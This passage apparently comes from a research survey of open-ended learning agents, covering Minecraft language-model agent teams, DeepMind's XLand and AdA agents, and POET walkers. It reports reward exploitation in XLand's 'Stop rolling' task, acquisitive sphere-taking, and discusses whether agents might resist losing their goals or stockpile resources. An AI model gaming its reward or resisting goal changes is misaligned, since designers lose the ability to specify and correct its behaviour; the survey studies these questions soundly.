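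Agents can also develop a library that nobody designed. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) gave four copies of a Google DeepMind coding agent one goal, killing the Ender Dragon. Because this task is fixed, the team is not a skill-accumulating agent in the sense used here, but its general instructions included building reusable tools. The four agents wrote 2,783 programs and between them kept 42 helper functions available. More than half of the programs refer to one helper, which makes leftover code from a timed-out program stop itself. Almost a quarter contain another, which works around a quirk in crafting. Both helpers deal with the control software, much like EvolvingBrain's traps.

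### Whether bad skills spread

In OpenKAGE, a bad skill can reach the whole group overnight. An agent is supposed to store only code that ran successfully and did what it was meant to do, but the agent itself judges whether the code qualifies. It can also combine several successful fragments into one skill and share it without running the combination.

As a safeguard, the system afterwards counts how often each skill runs or stops with an error, whoever calls it, and shows the skill's author the results each night. On DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, authors revised 160 skills in 232 rounds and withdrew skills 50 times. Only a skill's author may change it, so there are no competing versions.

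In 151 cases, a skill was called again after being revised, and the share of failed calls fell from 31 per cent before revision to 7 per cent after. Some of that fall would have happened anyway, because authors mostly revised skills after a run of failures, and such runs tend to end even without a revision. The failure rate rose in 29 cases.

Errors were no more common when agents used each other's skills (5.6 per cent of calls) than when they used their own (6.9 per cent), so broken code doesn't appear to have spread widely. But these figures count only programs that stopped with an error. A skill that runs without an error but achieves nothing counts as a success, and agents could keep using it for weeks. EvolvingBrain's memory partly prevents this by rejecting reports of success when the inventory and position haven't changed.

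### Resources out of sight

The ready-made commands in Voyager and many later agents do one of the hardest parts of the game for them. Voyager's `mineBlock`, for example, can find diamond ore inside solid rock because it searches the terrain data, including blocks the agent can't see. In *EviCraft*, Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this access to unseen terrain helps agents.

Their test uses the same agent, tools and worlds in two regimes. In the *loaded-state* regime, the tools can use everything in the terrain the game has loaded around the agent, as Voyager's can. In the *perception-grounded* regime, they can use only what the agent has touched or could see from up to 64 blocks away. The agent can look in all directions at once and never misidentifies a block, but its record of a block expires 20 seconds after the block was last in view.

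Each regime has two tasks. *Survival* lasts one hour of game time and has 22 milestones worth 10 to 300 points, from collecting wood to activating the portal that leads to the dragon. The score at time t, S(t), is the value of the highest milestone reached so far. The main result is the score at the end. A second measure also rewards speed:

nAUC = (1 / 300T) ∫₀ᵀ S(t) dt

Here T is the length of the run. An agent that scored nothing for half an hour, then reached a 90-point milestone and got no further, would have a final score of 90 and an nAUC of 0.15. *Discovery* lasts two hours, and its score is the number of different items the agent has held.

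Yi and colleagues tested six models, with 50 runs of each task in each regime. Three mid-sized models found a diamond in 76 to 94 per cent of loaded-state runs, but in only 32 to 40 per cent of perception-grounded runs, where they had to look for it. The strongest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, found one in 72 per cent of perception-grounded runs but usually failed at the next stage, reaching obsidian in 12 per cent of runs and never entering the Nether. In the loaded-state regime, it reached obsidian in 82 per cent of runs and entered the Nether in 52 per cent.

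The difficulty is almost entirely in the search. Yi and colleagues ran stages separately with one mid-sized model, which completed 148 of 150 attempts at stages with nothing hidden to find, but 41 of 150 at stages that required finding iron, diamonds, obsidian, a fortress or a portal. The loaded-state regime raised the second figure to 125. Letting the tools see through rock, while keeping the other limits, closed at least 93 per cent of the gap in the two models tested. People using the same tools and information found the diamond in 22 of 30 attempts, twice as many as the model, so the task is feasible.

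Limiting agents to realistic sight reduces breadth less than depth, because most items don't depend on anything buried. In Discovery, Kimi K3.1 Pro held an average of 137 kinds of item with realistic sight and 172 without that limit. Voyager averaged 63, though under different budgets and rules. With realistic sight, 63 to 79 per cent of the kinds of item agents held came from the surface.

Agents with realistic sight also dug blindly 2 to 23 times as often, and presumably collected more stone as a by-product. Yi and colleagues' agent had no growing skill library, so a library of good search methods might narrow the gap.

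### Steps that nobody mentions

Agents also fail when a task has prerequisites that its instructions leave out. For *MineExplorer*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) built 813 tasks of one to four steps. An instruction might ask for a block without mentioning that the agent must first make the right tool. To test general reasoning, they started from the MCU task list and removed every task that depended mainly on knowing Minecraft's peculiar rules.

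Claude Opus 4.6, the best model tested, completed 78 per cent of the one-step tasks and 24 per cent of the longer ones. Longer tasks have more steps at which to fail, even when none are hidden, but that explains only part of the gap. If the model had a 78 per cent chance of success at every step, it would have finished about half of the longer tasks. So either the hidden steps were much harder to carry out, or the model often failed to work out that it needed them.

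GPT-5.4 fell from 40 to 8 per cent. All the models date from early 2026 or earlier, so these scores don't show what the newest ones can do.

### Finishing the game and dividing the work

Late-2026 models have got much further than those scores suggest. The Gemini 4 Argon team started with nothing in a randomly generated world on Easy difficulty and killed the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes. To get there, it crossed the Nether, found a buried stronghold and activated the portal inside. Faldor and colleagues also mention two dragon kills by independent developers in 2026. One used a single Claude Opus 5 agent with 37 ready-made tools, and the other took place in a fixed world with no hostile monsters.

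The Gemini team's control software could detect blocks behind solid rock, as in EviCraft's loaded-state regime, so the team's success doesn't show that agents can now search as people do. The result also comes from a single run, with 605 deaths. Hidden steps remained a problem too. Crystals on top of tall pillars kept healing the dragon, and one agent pointed this out almost eight hours after the portal opened, even though the model's training data presumably described the crystals many times.

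Ten minutes into the run, one of the four agents proposed a division of labour in the game's chat, although nobody had assigned them roles. They soon settled into different jobs: one collected food and supplies, one made tools, one prepared the Nether portal and one went underground for diamonds. Project Sid (2024), an earlier simulation of much larger Minecraft societies, also reported that agents took up specialised roles.

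The team kept common supplies in chests, and after five and a half hours one chest held 15 ender pearls. The portal took twelve eyes of ender, each made from a pearl, and players throw extra eyes to locate the portal. Three spare pearls are a sensible reserve for this, so this is not stockpiling. Faldor and colleagues don't list everything the team held, so larger surpluses could have gone unrecorded.

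### How many kinds of activity appear

The next table compares the agents on six kinds of activity: gathering, crafting, fighting, building, farming and trading. It includes only activities that the published accounts describe or test.

| Agent | Kinds of activity | What the designers asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Voyager | Gathering, crafting, fighting | New discoveries, with building, planting and trading excluded |
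| VoyagerVision | Gathering, crafting, building | Mostly building |
| MineEvolve | Gathering, crafting | Specified items |
| EvolvingBrain | Gathering, crafting | Specified items |
| OpenKAGE | Gathering, crafting, fighting, building, farming | Survival, exploration and building |
| Gemini 4 Argon team | Gathering, crafting, fighting, building | Killing the dragon |

OpenKAGE has the widest range of activities and the loosest instructions. A single goal can also produce a broad range if reaching it requires many kinds of work. The Gemini team's agents, for example, built bridges, shelters and a staircase because they needed them to reach the dragon and survive. We can't tell from either case what these models would do if nobody gave them any aims.

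No row includes trading. OpenKAGE's agents couldn't trade because they were in separate worlds, and the Gemini agents shared a store. Language models do exchange goods when a world makes it worthwhile. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) puts teams into ALEM, a survival world in the style of Crafter where agents can request and give resources. Each agent has a speciality, and on the hardest setting agents succeed at special actions outside their own speciality only a tenth of the time.

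GPT-5.4 traded the most, making 48.9 exchanges to Gemini 3.1 Pro's 29.3. But on the hardest setting it earned only 4 per cent of the available coordination reward, compared with Gemini's 17.5 per cent. Much of its trading evidently did little to help with the team's joint tasks.

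## XLand: agents trained on a changing stream of generated games

Unlike Voyager and its successors, DeepMind's XLand agents start with no knowledge of their world. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) trained them by reinforcement learning on millions of short generated games, and kept adjusting which games each agent received based on what it could already do. Instead of a skill library, each agent has a single neural network that takes the current goal as an input.

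XLand also allows a comparison that is rare in this field, between early agents rewarded for changing their situation and later agents rewarded for reaching a specified result. Both groups had the same kind of world and the same actions.

### What a task consists of

XLand is a simulated three-dimensional space of blocks, ramps and floors at different heights. A player sees it in the first person and can walk, look around, pick up an object with a beam and use one gadget. The *freeze* gadget fixes an object in place for five seconds. The *tagging* gadget removes an object or another player for three seconds, then returns it to where it started.

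Each task combines a world, a game and one or two co-players. The world is the starting arrangement of landscape, objects and players. A program builds the landscape from tiles, and a grid of 9 by 9 tiles allows more than 10¹⁶ landscapes. Test worlds contain 12 movable objects, one for each combination of three colours and four shapes (cube, sphere, pyramid and slab). The co-players range from one that never moves to agents from earlier rounds of training.

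The game gives each player a goal built from four relations: *near* (within a metre), *on*, *see* and *hold*. Applied to the objects, players and coloured floors, these relations yield 212 basic conditions, such as "hold the purple sphere". A goal has up to three options, each with up to three conditions, any of which can be negated. For example, an agent might succeed either by holding a purple sphere while near a yellow one, or by standing near the yellow sphere and seeing an opponent who isn't holding it. Hide-and-seek, which OpenAI had used in an earlier experiment, takes one condition per player. The seeker must see the hider, and the hider must stay out of the seeker's view.

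At each step, the agent's reward is 1 if its goal holds and 0 if it doesn't. An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes, with later rewards discounted at γ = 0.99. The score therefore depends on how long the goal holds, not how many times the agent achieves it. The trained agent acts without seeing its reward, so it has to judge from the images it receives whether it has succeeded.

### How the program chooses tasks

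Most randomly generated tasks are too easy or too hard to teach an agent anything. Before a task enters training, the agent therefore plays it ten times, and so does a control player that moves at random. The program admits the task if it passes three tests:

- The agent rarely gets a high score, so it hasn't already mastered the task.
- The agent usually beats the random player by some margin, so the task isn't hopeless.
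- The random player does badly on average, so the task takes some skill.

In an example from Stooke and colleagues, a high score is anything above 450, the agent must beat the random player by at least 2 points in all ten attempts, and the random player must average less than 5. The program accepts a task on which the agent scores between 20 and 300 and the random player scores between 0 and 3. If the agent reaches 500 even once, the program rejects the task as too easy.

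The thresholds change during training. DeepMind trained a population of agents at the same time, each with its own thresholds and so its own stream of tasks. At intervals, the system compared the agents on a separate set of validation tasks. When one agent did at least as well as another on every measure and clearly better overall, a copy of it replaced the weaker agent. The copy kept the stronger agent's network, training tasks and thresholds, with random changes to some of the settings.

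In later generations, these comparisons used measures that favoured breadth. Stooke and colleagues divided an agent's score on each game by the best score that a mixture of previously trained agents could achieve, then ranked the results. The *10th percentile* is the level that the agent reaches on at least 90 per cent of games. It stays at zero if the agent scores nothing on more than a tenth of them, however well it does on the rest.

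The designers therefore selected for broad ability, even though the reward in each episode came only from the current goal. That reward is still a task reward in the sense used here, because the designers' four relations determine what can count as success. But the designers partly asked for the breadth of the final agents, as they did with Voyager.

Task selection had a large effect on performance. When Stooke and colleagues removed the three tests from the later stage of training, the 10th-percentile score fell by about 65 per cent. Replacing the evolving population with eight agents on fixed settings lowered the score by about 20 per cent. Voyager also lost most of its progress when it was given tasks at random, although it otherwise has little in common with these agents.

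The tasks became harder as the agents improved, though no one had scheduled this. The tasks that passed the tests came to involve stronger opponents, more competitive games and goals with fewer options. More of them also required the agent to change several things before earning any reward.

DeepMind repeated the process for five generations. At the end of each, the best agent joined the pool of co-players and became a teacher for the next generation, which imitated its behaviour for the first 4 billion steps. DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) reports that each agent in the final generation trained on 3.4 million different tasks for 200 billion steps, equivalent to more than 800 years of play at normal speed.

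### Rewarding change instead of success

The first two generations used a different reward, called *self reward-play*. The agent first earned a point for making its goal true. It then earned another for making the goal false again, then another for making it true, and so on, without the world starting afresh. If r(t) is the ordinary reward at step t, the new reward is:

r′(t) = |r(t) − r(t−1)|

Self reward-play was meant to get agents to interact with the world. Under the ordinary reward, an agent that moves things around may accidentally undo a success it can't see, so it learns to leave things alone. Self reward-play removes that risk because undoing a success also earns a point.

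Suppose the goal is to hold a purple sphere, and the agent starts without it. The table shows two ways the agent could behave over eight steps.

| Behaviour | Whether the goal holds at each step | Ordinary reward | Self reward-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks up the sphere and keeps it | 0 0 1 1 1 1 1 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Keeps picking it up and dropping it | 0 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 | 3 | 6 |

The learning algorithm sets γ to 0 whenever a change occurs, so the agent plans only as far as the next change, and the sooner that change comes, the better.

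An agent that does well under this reward can turn a condition on and off at will, which is close to the idea behind empowerment. However, the designers choose the condition, and the agent gets no extra reward for being able to control several conditions. Self reward-play is best described as a change-seeking objective, somewhere between a task reward and a repertoire objective.

Stooke and colleagues tested the best agent from each generation on 11,746 tasks that it had not trained on.

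| Measure on the test tasks | Generation 2, rewarded for change | Generation 5, rewarded for success |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with any reward at all | 91% | 95% |
| 10th-percentile score | 23% | 82% |
| Median score | 79% | 112% |

Scores above 100 per cent are possible because the benchmark is the best result from a fixed set of older agents, not a perfect score.

The change-seeking agent could reach its goal at least briefly in nearly as many tasks as the final agent, but it was much worse at staying there. This is expected given its reward, since an agent that undoes each success as soon as possible will spend much of its time outside the goal state.

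The table can't show how much of the gap came from the reward, because generation 5 also had three more generations of training and inherited behaviour from generation 2 through a chain of teachers. The selection rule changed as well. The first two generations favoured agents that earned some reward on the most tasks, while later generations used the percentile scores. Generation 3 quickly overtook generation 2, which suggests that the new objective mattered, but the new selection rule may also have helped.

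A separate experiment gives better evidence about how the change-seeking reward affected agents starting from scratch. With self reward-play and the task tests, these agents earned some reward in 84 per cent of tasks after 16 billion steps. Removing either one made them perform significantly worse. When Stooke and colleagues removed both, along with the special treatment of γ, the agents learned nothing useful.

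The two rewards should also lead agents to treat objects differently. An agent rewarded for holding a sphere has a reason to keep it until the episode ends, whereas a change-seeking agent must let go of it to earn another point. This follows from the formula, but no published observation confirms it, since the descriptions of behaviour cover only generations 4 and 5.

### What the agents did in single episodes

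Those descriptions come from hand-made tasks that the agents never trained on. Many are based on a single filmed episode, so they show that a behaviour is possible but not how common it is.

In one episode, the agent had to get a black cube and a yellow cube near a purple one but not near each other, which meant putting the three in a row with purple in the middle. It first pushed all three together and looked at them, then rearranged them repeatedly. After about 50 seconds, it found a working arrangement by chance, looked at it and stopped.

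The agent stopped even though it had no reward signal indicating that it had finished. The researchers could usually tell from its network's internal activity whether the goal was currently met, so the network tracked success. The agent did not tend to keep moving things once it had what it needed, but it also had nothing further to gain.

Another film shows the agent changing its plan. Its network estimates the reward it would get from each option in a goal, and the agent can switch options when the estimates change. At first, the agent aimed to put a black pyramid on an orange floor. About two and a half seconds in, it saw a yellow sphere. Its estimate for another option, putting the pyramid near that sphere, rose sharply, and the agent did that instead.

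In the best-known episode, the agent had to get near a purple pyramid on a higher floor, but nothing led up there. It walked around the obstacle and began throwing objects. After about five seconds, a slab landed with one end on the upper floor, forming a ramp. The agent froze the slab, walked up it and reached the pyramid.

No XLand goal mentions a slab, so the agent was using an object that had never been a target. It is less clear that it meant to build a ramp. Stooke and colleagues suggest that it may have been looking for a ramp hidden under the objects, or that it just moves things around when it doesn't know what to do. DeepMind notes that such behaviours often look accidental but occur consistently, and shows the same agents reaching the pyramid in several ways.

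This may not have been reliable, because the agent never scored on "Tool Use Climb 1", a hand-made task in which it must use objects to reach a target on a higher floor. It did succeed on a related task that involved crossing a gap. Either the filmed task was an easier version or successes were rare enough to be missed in the main evaluation.

In a game based on rock-paper-scissors, players scored by holding a sphere of a colour that the opponent's sphere didn't beat. The opponent always went for the yellow sphere. The generation 4 agent tended to choose a sphere at random and scored nothing when it picked black. The generation 5 agent took the yellow sphere from the opponent and kept it while the opponent tried to get it back.

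Taking the yellow sphere satisfied the agent's goal, and the agent took nothing beyond that. The choice still looks like a more acquisitive strategy, especially since the purple sphere would also have scored and nobody else wanted it. Stooke and colleagues also noticed that agents tagged players who were holding an object relevant to the agents' own goal, whatever those players were trying to do. Both habits could easily come from training on competitive games, where an opponent holding such an object is often a threat.

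Among these tests, "Stop rolling" produced the behaviour closest to an exploit. The agent is on a slope with a purple sphere and scores whenever it is not holding the sphere and the sphere is not touching the bottom floor. The generation 4 agent lifted the sphere and dropped it, scoring while the sphere was in the air. The next generation's agent threw the sphere up the slope and blocked it with its body. It often trapped the sphere against a wall and then scored for the rest of the episode without moving.

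Lifting and dropping the sphere exploits the wording of the goal, since a falling sphere satisfies both conditions. The exploit is weak because it earned reward only briefly, and the agent hadn't learned it by practising this task, which was new to it. The later agent's solution was closer to what the designers wanted and earned more reward. But there is no reason to expect better training to remove an exploit that earns more reward than the intended solution.

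### What repeated tests showed

Other findings are based on many more episodes. To study how agents treat each other, Stooke and colleagues saved the generation 5 agent at 13 points in training, 10 billion steps apart. They played each version against all 13, including itself, for a total of 169 pairings. These versions had not trained against each other.

Each pairing played hide-and-seek in 1,000 different worlds. Later versions were better at both hiding and seeking, even though they had not trained on the game. They had encountered related goals in training, such as seeing a player who was busy with something else.

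The second game was based on Chicken, in which two players each have an incentive to dominate but both lose if both try. It also used 1,000 worlds for each pairing. As training progressed, the agent cooperated more often with a copy of itself, but it was more likely to dominate when it played versions from early in training. Stooke and colleagues suggest that cooperation works only if both players are competent enough to do their part.

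The XLand version of Chicken is a weaker test of cooperation than the usual one. In its payoff table, a player with a cooperative partner gets 2 for dominating and 1 for cooperating, but the reward in XLand is never more than 1 per step. The 2 represents two separate ways of earning the same reward, so an agent that cooperates gives up some convenience but no reward. It can therefore learn to cooperate without learning any restraint.

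A third game tested whether agents avoid conflict. One player could score by putting either the purple or the yellow sphere on an orange floor, while the other needed the yellow sphere on a grey floor. Both spheres were equally easy to reach, so the first player's only apparent reason to choose purple was to stay out of the other's way. Later versions of the agent chose purple more often than early ones, although this didn't necessarily raise their average score. The early versions scored less and less as their opponents improved.

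Each pairing played this game 1,000 times, but always in the same world. If the agent had gradually come to prefer purple objects, or one side of that layout, the results would look the same. Stooke and colleagues don't describe a version with the colours or positions swapped.

Another test changed the goal partway through an episode, which never happened in training. It used 500 simple test tasks, with each episode extended to three minutes. The agent pursued one goal for the first minute and received another for the remaining two. It did almost exactly as well on the new goal as an agent whose memory had been wiped when the goal changed.

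The test shows that the agent can follow new instructions. Instrumental convergence suggests that an agent with a fixed aim could have reason to resist losing it, but the test can't show whether an agent able to resist would do so, because this one had no warning of the change and no action that could prevent it. The network's design also made switching easy. The part that remembers the episode never receives the goal, which enters only at a later stage, and Stooke and colleagues think this may be why the agent adapted so readily.

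All the comparisons between versions also come from one generation of training. The large number of episodes makes chance results within that generation unlikely, but another run might have produced an agent with different social habits.

### What the agents couldn't do

The final agent earned at least some reward on every generated test task that a person could complete. Nearly all of the remaining tasks required it to make an opponent hold an object or stand on a particular floor, which a player can't do if the opponent resists. In one other task, a rare physics bug had put the required object out of reach.

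The agent did less well on hand-made tasks, never scoring on 6 of the 42. Its failures on these tasks are more informative because several have an identifiable cause.

Some tasks put a chasm between the agent and an object it had to reach. The agent should have built a ramp across, but it fell in and couldn't get out. The reward didn't favour recklessness, but the program that generated the training worlds never made a place that a player couldn't leave, so in 200 billion steps the agent was never punished for being careless near edges.

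The agent also failed when it needed several ramps in a row to climb from floor to floor. This fits the suggestion that it made single ramps by throwing objects around, since several lucky throws in the right order are much less likely than one.

In another kind of task, the agent had to get a co-player onto a certain floor. The co-player was programmed to follow the agent, so the agent only had to walk there. But it couldn't see the co-player's goal, and it never moved around to see how the co-player would respond, though it had experimented with cubes in this way.

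After 100 million more training steps on the easiest version of the task, which took about half an hour, the agent reliably led the co-player to the right floor. Across a range of hand-made tasks, the same amount of practice raised its average score from 39 to 77 per cent of the maximum. Agents trained from scratch for the same time averaged 9 per cent and mostly scored nothing.

The XLand agent can therefore handle an enormous number of goals, but they involve only a few kinds of activity: finding objects, carrying them, putting them somewhere, watching other players and getting in their way. It has no opportunity to craft, farm or trade. The world and the goal language impose these limits, so they don't show what the agent would have done with more options.

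### AdA: learning the rules during play

Two years later, DeepMind added something like crafting. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) introduced XLand 2.0, in which objects can turn into other objects according to *production rules*. Each rule has a condition and a result. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might disappear and a purple cube appear. The game can hide some or all of a rule, so the agent has to discover it by trying things out.

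The agent, AdA, gets several attempts at each task, up to six during training. Each attempt lasts between 10 and 40 seconds, after which the objects return to their starting positions but the agent keeps its memory. Unlike the 2021 agents, AdA also receives its previous reward as an input, which gives it a direct signal when something has worked. Its network stays fixed while it plays, so all the learning within a task takes place in its memory.

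AdA also trained on an adapting stream of tasks. One method kept an archive of tasks on which the agent seemed to fall furthest short of what it could achieve, and replaced the least useful ones as better candidates appeared. Agents trained this way did much better than those given tasks at random. As in 2021, the tasks became more complex as the agent improved, although neither selection method was designed to make them more complex.

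Bauer and colleagues trained AdA without the extra rewards and evolving populations that DeepMind had used in earlier generations. AdA's success shows that a change-seeking reward isn't always necessary to get an agent started in a world like this, but the 2021 agents may still have needed one, since their learning algorithm, network and tasks were all different.

AdA improved with more attempts on over 80 per cent of 1,000 new generated tasks. On 30 hand-made tasks, its median score rose about as quickly as human players' did over the same number of attempts. The human players complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores, so the comparison is better evidence of how quickly each improved than of who played better.

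One of these tasks, "Wrong Pair Disappears", requires the agent to hold a black cube that doesn't exist at the start. There are two hidden rules: one makes the cube, and the other destroys the objects needed to make it. In its first attempts, AdA tried different combinations and either found the solution or reached a dead end. Later, it went straight to the right objects and combined them more efficiently. After eight attempts, it scored nearly as well as a version that had received extra training on these tasks.

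AdA also failed at "Spacer Tool", a task that people managed. It required using one object to move another, a situation that is extremely rare in the training tasks. As with the chasms, the generator had given the agent little or no opportunity to learn the skill it needed.

Bauer and colleagues trained a separate version of the agent for tasks in which two players share a goal. Two copies of this agent did much better together than one copy with a partner that moved at random. The researchers take this as a sign that the copies were dividing the work, but some of the gap may come from harm done by the random partner, for instance by triggering a rule that destroys something useful. Their example of two agents passing objects over a wall is clearer evidence that agents divided the work, and as with the Gemini team in Minecraft, nobody had assigned the roles.

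*XLand-MiniGrid* (2024) is a simpler version of XLand on a flat grid, and thousands of copies can run at once on a single graphics processor. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this version. The agent is never told the goal or the rules directly, and it receives one reward at the end if it succeeds. DeepMind's work on agents for many worlds has since moved towards existing video games with SIMA 2, the subject of NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*.

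### Why stockpiling could hardly appear

None of the published XLand results describes hoarding, but this is very weak evidence that the agents had no tendency to hoard. Players have no inventory and can carry only what they hold with a beam. In the 2021 version, objects don't wear out and nothing consumes them. A test world contains one object of each kind, so an agent couldn't collect a surplus of yellow spheres, for example.

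The agent also has no incentive to collect extra objects, because it earns 1 per step once the goal holds and more objects don't increase that. One hand-made task does require two players to gather five particular objects in one place, but only because that is the task's goal.

The agents also have little time, since everything resets after two minutes. As with Dreamer in Minecraft, discounting gives them little reason to prepare for later needs, because a reward one minute away counts for about 1 per cent of the same reward now.

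The clearest sign of hoarding in XLand would be an agent repeatedly moving objects to one place, or guarding them, when its goal didn't require it. Stooke and colleagues describe agents throwing objects around, but they don't report how many unneeded objects the agents moved or where those objects ended up.

XLand 2.0 comes a little closer to a world with resources, because an agent can use up something it needs. Its deliberate dead-end rules turn useful objects into useless ones and can make a task impossible to finish. An agent that triggered every rule it could would often ruin its chances of finishing. Agents therefore learn to be selective about what they use, but not to save anything for later, because every object comes back within 40 seconds.

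Stockpiling would make more sense in an XLand where objects could run out and goals changed unpredictably during an episode. An agent might then benefit from keeping objects it had no present use for, and researchers could compare how many it kept under each kind of reward. The 2021 test with changing goals partly met these conditions, but its agents had trained with only one goal per episode and so had never had a reason to prepare for another.

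## POET: walkers and obstacle courses that evolve together

POET, the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, spreads skills over a population of agents, whereas XLand's designers selected for a single agent that could play almost any game. Each POET agent is a simulated two-legged walker paired with its own obstacle course, and the algorithm keeps generating new courses while the walkers learn to cross them. A run produces a population with a broad range of skills, but each walker is good at little besides its own course.

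### How the algorithm works

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, used a walker with four motorised joints, two at the hips and two at the knees. A small neural network receives 24 numbers, ten of them from rangefinders that detect the terrain, and sets the joints' movements. At each step the walker earns:

r = 130 × Δx − 5 × Δ(body angle) − 0.00035 × (torque)

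Here Δx is the distance the walker moved forward and torque is the effort of its motors. If the walker falls, it gets −100 for that step and the attempt ends. Otherwise the attempt lasts until it reaches the far end or 2,000 steps have passed. A course counts as solved when the walker reaches the end with a total of at least 230, which the researchers chose because walkers scoring above it moved reasonably efficiently.

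A run begins with one flat course and one walker whose network is random. The algorithm then cycles through five operations, some of them only at intervals:

1. It copies courses whose walkers score at least 200 and randomly changes some of their obstacle settings.
2. It tries the parent course's walker on each new course and keeps the course only if the score is between 50 and 300.
3. It gives priority to the most novel of these courses. Novelty is the average distance between a course's settings and those of the five most similar courses, past or present.
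4. It trains each walker on its own course. The training method, an *evolution strategy*, makes 512 slightly altered copies of the network, scores them all, and shifts the network towards the copies that did best.
5. It tries every walker on all the other courses. If a visitor beats the resident, either at once or after one training step, a copy of the visitor replaces the resident. This is agent transfer.

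Suppose a walker scores 260 on a course with low stumps, and mutation produces three new courses. The walker scores 310 on the first, 180 on the second and −60 on the third. Only the second passes POET's filter, because the first is too easy and the third too hard to teach the walker much. XLand's task filter had the same purpose. When the population is full (20 courses in the main runs), POET removes the oldest pairs to make room for new ones.

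The preference for novelty applies only to the courses. Each walker earns a task reward for crossing one course efficiently and gains nothing from having a second skill.

### Why directly trained walkers stopped

To test whether the changing courses mattered, Wang and colleagues took five hard courses that POET had created and solved, and trained new walkers on each from scratch with the same evolution strategy. POET's walkers scored above 230 on all five.

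| Course | Best score in five direct attempts |
|---|---|
| Wide gaps | 17.9 |
| Rugged hills | 39.6 |
| High stumps | 13.6 |
| Very tall steps | 24.0 |
| Rough ground with gaps and stumps | 19.2 |

The directly trained walkers had learned to move forward and then freeze in front of an obstacle. At a wide gap, one slowly lowered a foot to the bottom and balanced there until time ran out.

The fall penalty explains why. Imagine a walker that has earned 18 points when it reaches a gap. If it stops, it keeps them, and if it falls, it ends with −82. Let p be its chance of getting across and G the further points it would then earn. Trying pays on average only if:

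pG > 100(1 − p), which means p > 100 / (100 + G)

If the walker would earn 30 more points after crossing the first obstacle and then stop at the next, it needs a 77 per cent chance of crossing for the attempt to be worthwhile. If it could finish the course and earn 280 more points, it would need a 26 per cent chance. A walker that has only just learned to move has a much lower chance than either.

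The training method makes stopping hard to unlearn. It only tests networks close to the current one, and a version of a stationary walker that moves slightly further forward will usually fall into the gap. The method, an evolution strategy, also converts scores into ranks, so a copy that happened to cross the whole course would rank first among 512, but its lead of hundreds of points would be ignored.

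Stopping was therefore the best policy within reach, though far from the best possible one. It results from the designers' penalty for falling and a course with no easier obstacle to practise on. It isn't an exploit, because it scores badly and doesn't use a flaw in the world. Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, suggest that walkers in their tests developed the same habit when other training methods gave them too many overly hard courses.

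POET mostly avoids this trap because a walker meets small gaps before large ones. But gradual practice alone wasn't enough. Wang and colleagues also started walkers on flat ground and raised the obstacle settings step by step towards courses that POET had solved, allowing as many training steps as POET had used to reach them. They graded the target courses by how many of three thresholds each one met.

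| Obstacle | Standard test course | Threshold | Highest setting allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stump height | 2.0 | 2.4 | 5.0 |
| Gap width | 3.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| Roughness | 1.0 | 4.5 | 10.0 |

A course is "challenging" if it meets one threshold, "very challenging" if it meets two and "extremely challenging" if it meets three. Gradual training often solved the challenging courses but fell well short on the two harder levels.

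These comparisons favour POET, because every target was a course it had already solved. The algorithm can't aim at a course chosen in advance, and the researchers acknowledge that it may never reach one. The results show that POET finds solutions that direct training misses, but not which method would do better on an independently chosen course.

### The kneeling walker

One walker's history shows what agent transfer adds. On the original flat course, the walker learned to shuffle along without fully standing up. This gait was good enough to finish the course, and small changes to it didn't help.

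At iteration 400, POET modified the flat course to create a new one with small stumps, and placed a copy of the kneeling walker there. The copy kept tripping, but over several hundred iterations it learned to stand up and jump over the stumps. At iteration 1,175, POET tried the standing walker on the flat course, where it outperformed and replaced the kneeling one. More training on flat ground then made the new gait faster and use less energy.

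Wang and colleagues also trained the kneeling walker on the flat course for 3,000 iterations without any transfers. Its gait barely changed, and it scored 309. The standing walker scored 349 after the same amount of training. Both covered the same distance, so nearly all of the 40-point difference must come from the standing walker using less effort.

The kneeling gait had already passed the test for a solved course by a wide margin. It wasn't an exploit, because it achieved what the designers asked for, but if the agent had only needed to pass the test, there would have been no pressure to improve. Stumps created a pressure to stand that was absent on flat ground.

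In each of three runs, POET compared a resident walker with all its rivals about 19,000 times, and replaced the resident in 49 to 54 per cent of cases. Many of the winning rivals were probably just lucky. When the same team later required a rival to beat the resident's best score from its last five tests, the replacement rate fell from 50 to 22 per cent. POET still produced courses that were as varied and difficult, with about 20 per cent less computation.

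Even so, agent transfer seems essential for the hardest courses. In three runs without it, POET solved no extremely challenging courses, and the courses it did solve covered less of the possible range.

Dharna, Hoover and colleagues (2022) later examined which transfers matter in *Transfer Dynamics in Emergent Evolutionary Curricula*. They adapted POET to a simple dungeon game modelled on Zelda and sorted the generated levels into groups of similar ones. Agents seldom transferred successfully between groups, but the researchers found that these rare transfers were crucial to the system's success. This fits the example of the kneeling walker, which improved on flat ground because its copy had spent time in another environment.

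### Specialists and generalists

POET's courses vary in five ways: the height of stumps, the width of gaps, the height and number of steps, and the roughness of the ground. The three main runs left out steps. Within those limits the population was diverse, and each run solved courses at all three levels of difficulty. But every skill is a way of walking or jumping forwards. The world offers no other activity, so we can't attribute this narrow range of skills to the objective.

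Each walker's skills were narrow. A follow-up study, *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020), tested the walkers from the first 80 courses of a run on all 80, and none could solve most of them. Most walkers did badly on courses that appeared much later than their own, which were usually harder. They also had limited success on earlier courses.

A walker is trained and rewarded only on its own course, so it can lose skills that the course doesn't require. The original POET also stores each course's random seed, which fixes the position of every obstacle, so a walker can fit its gait to one exact sequence of stumps and gaps.

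Unlike POET, Parker-Holder and colleagues' ACCEL evolves courses for a single walker. It keeps courses with high *regret* and makes small edits to them. Regret is the estimated gap between the walker's score and the best possible score on a course. An impossible course has no regret because no walker could do better on it.

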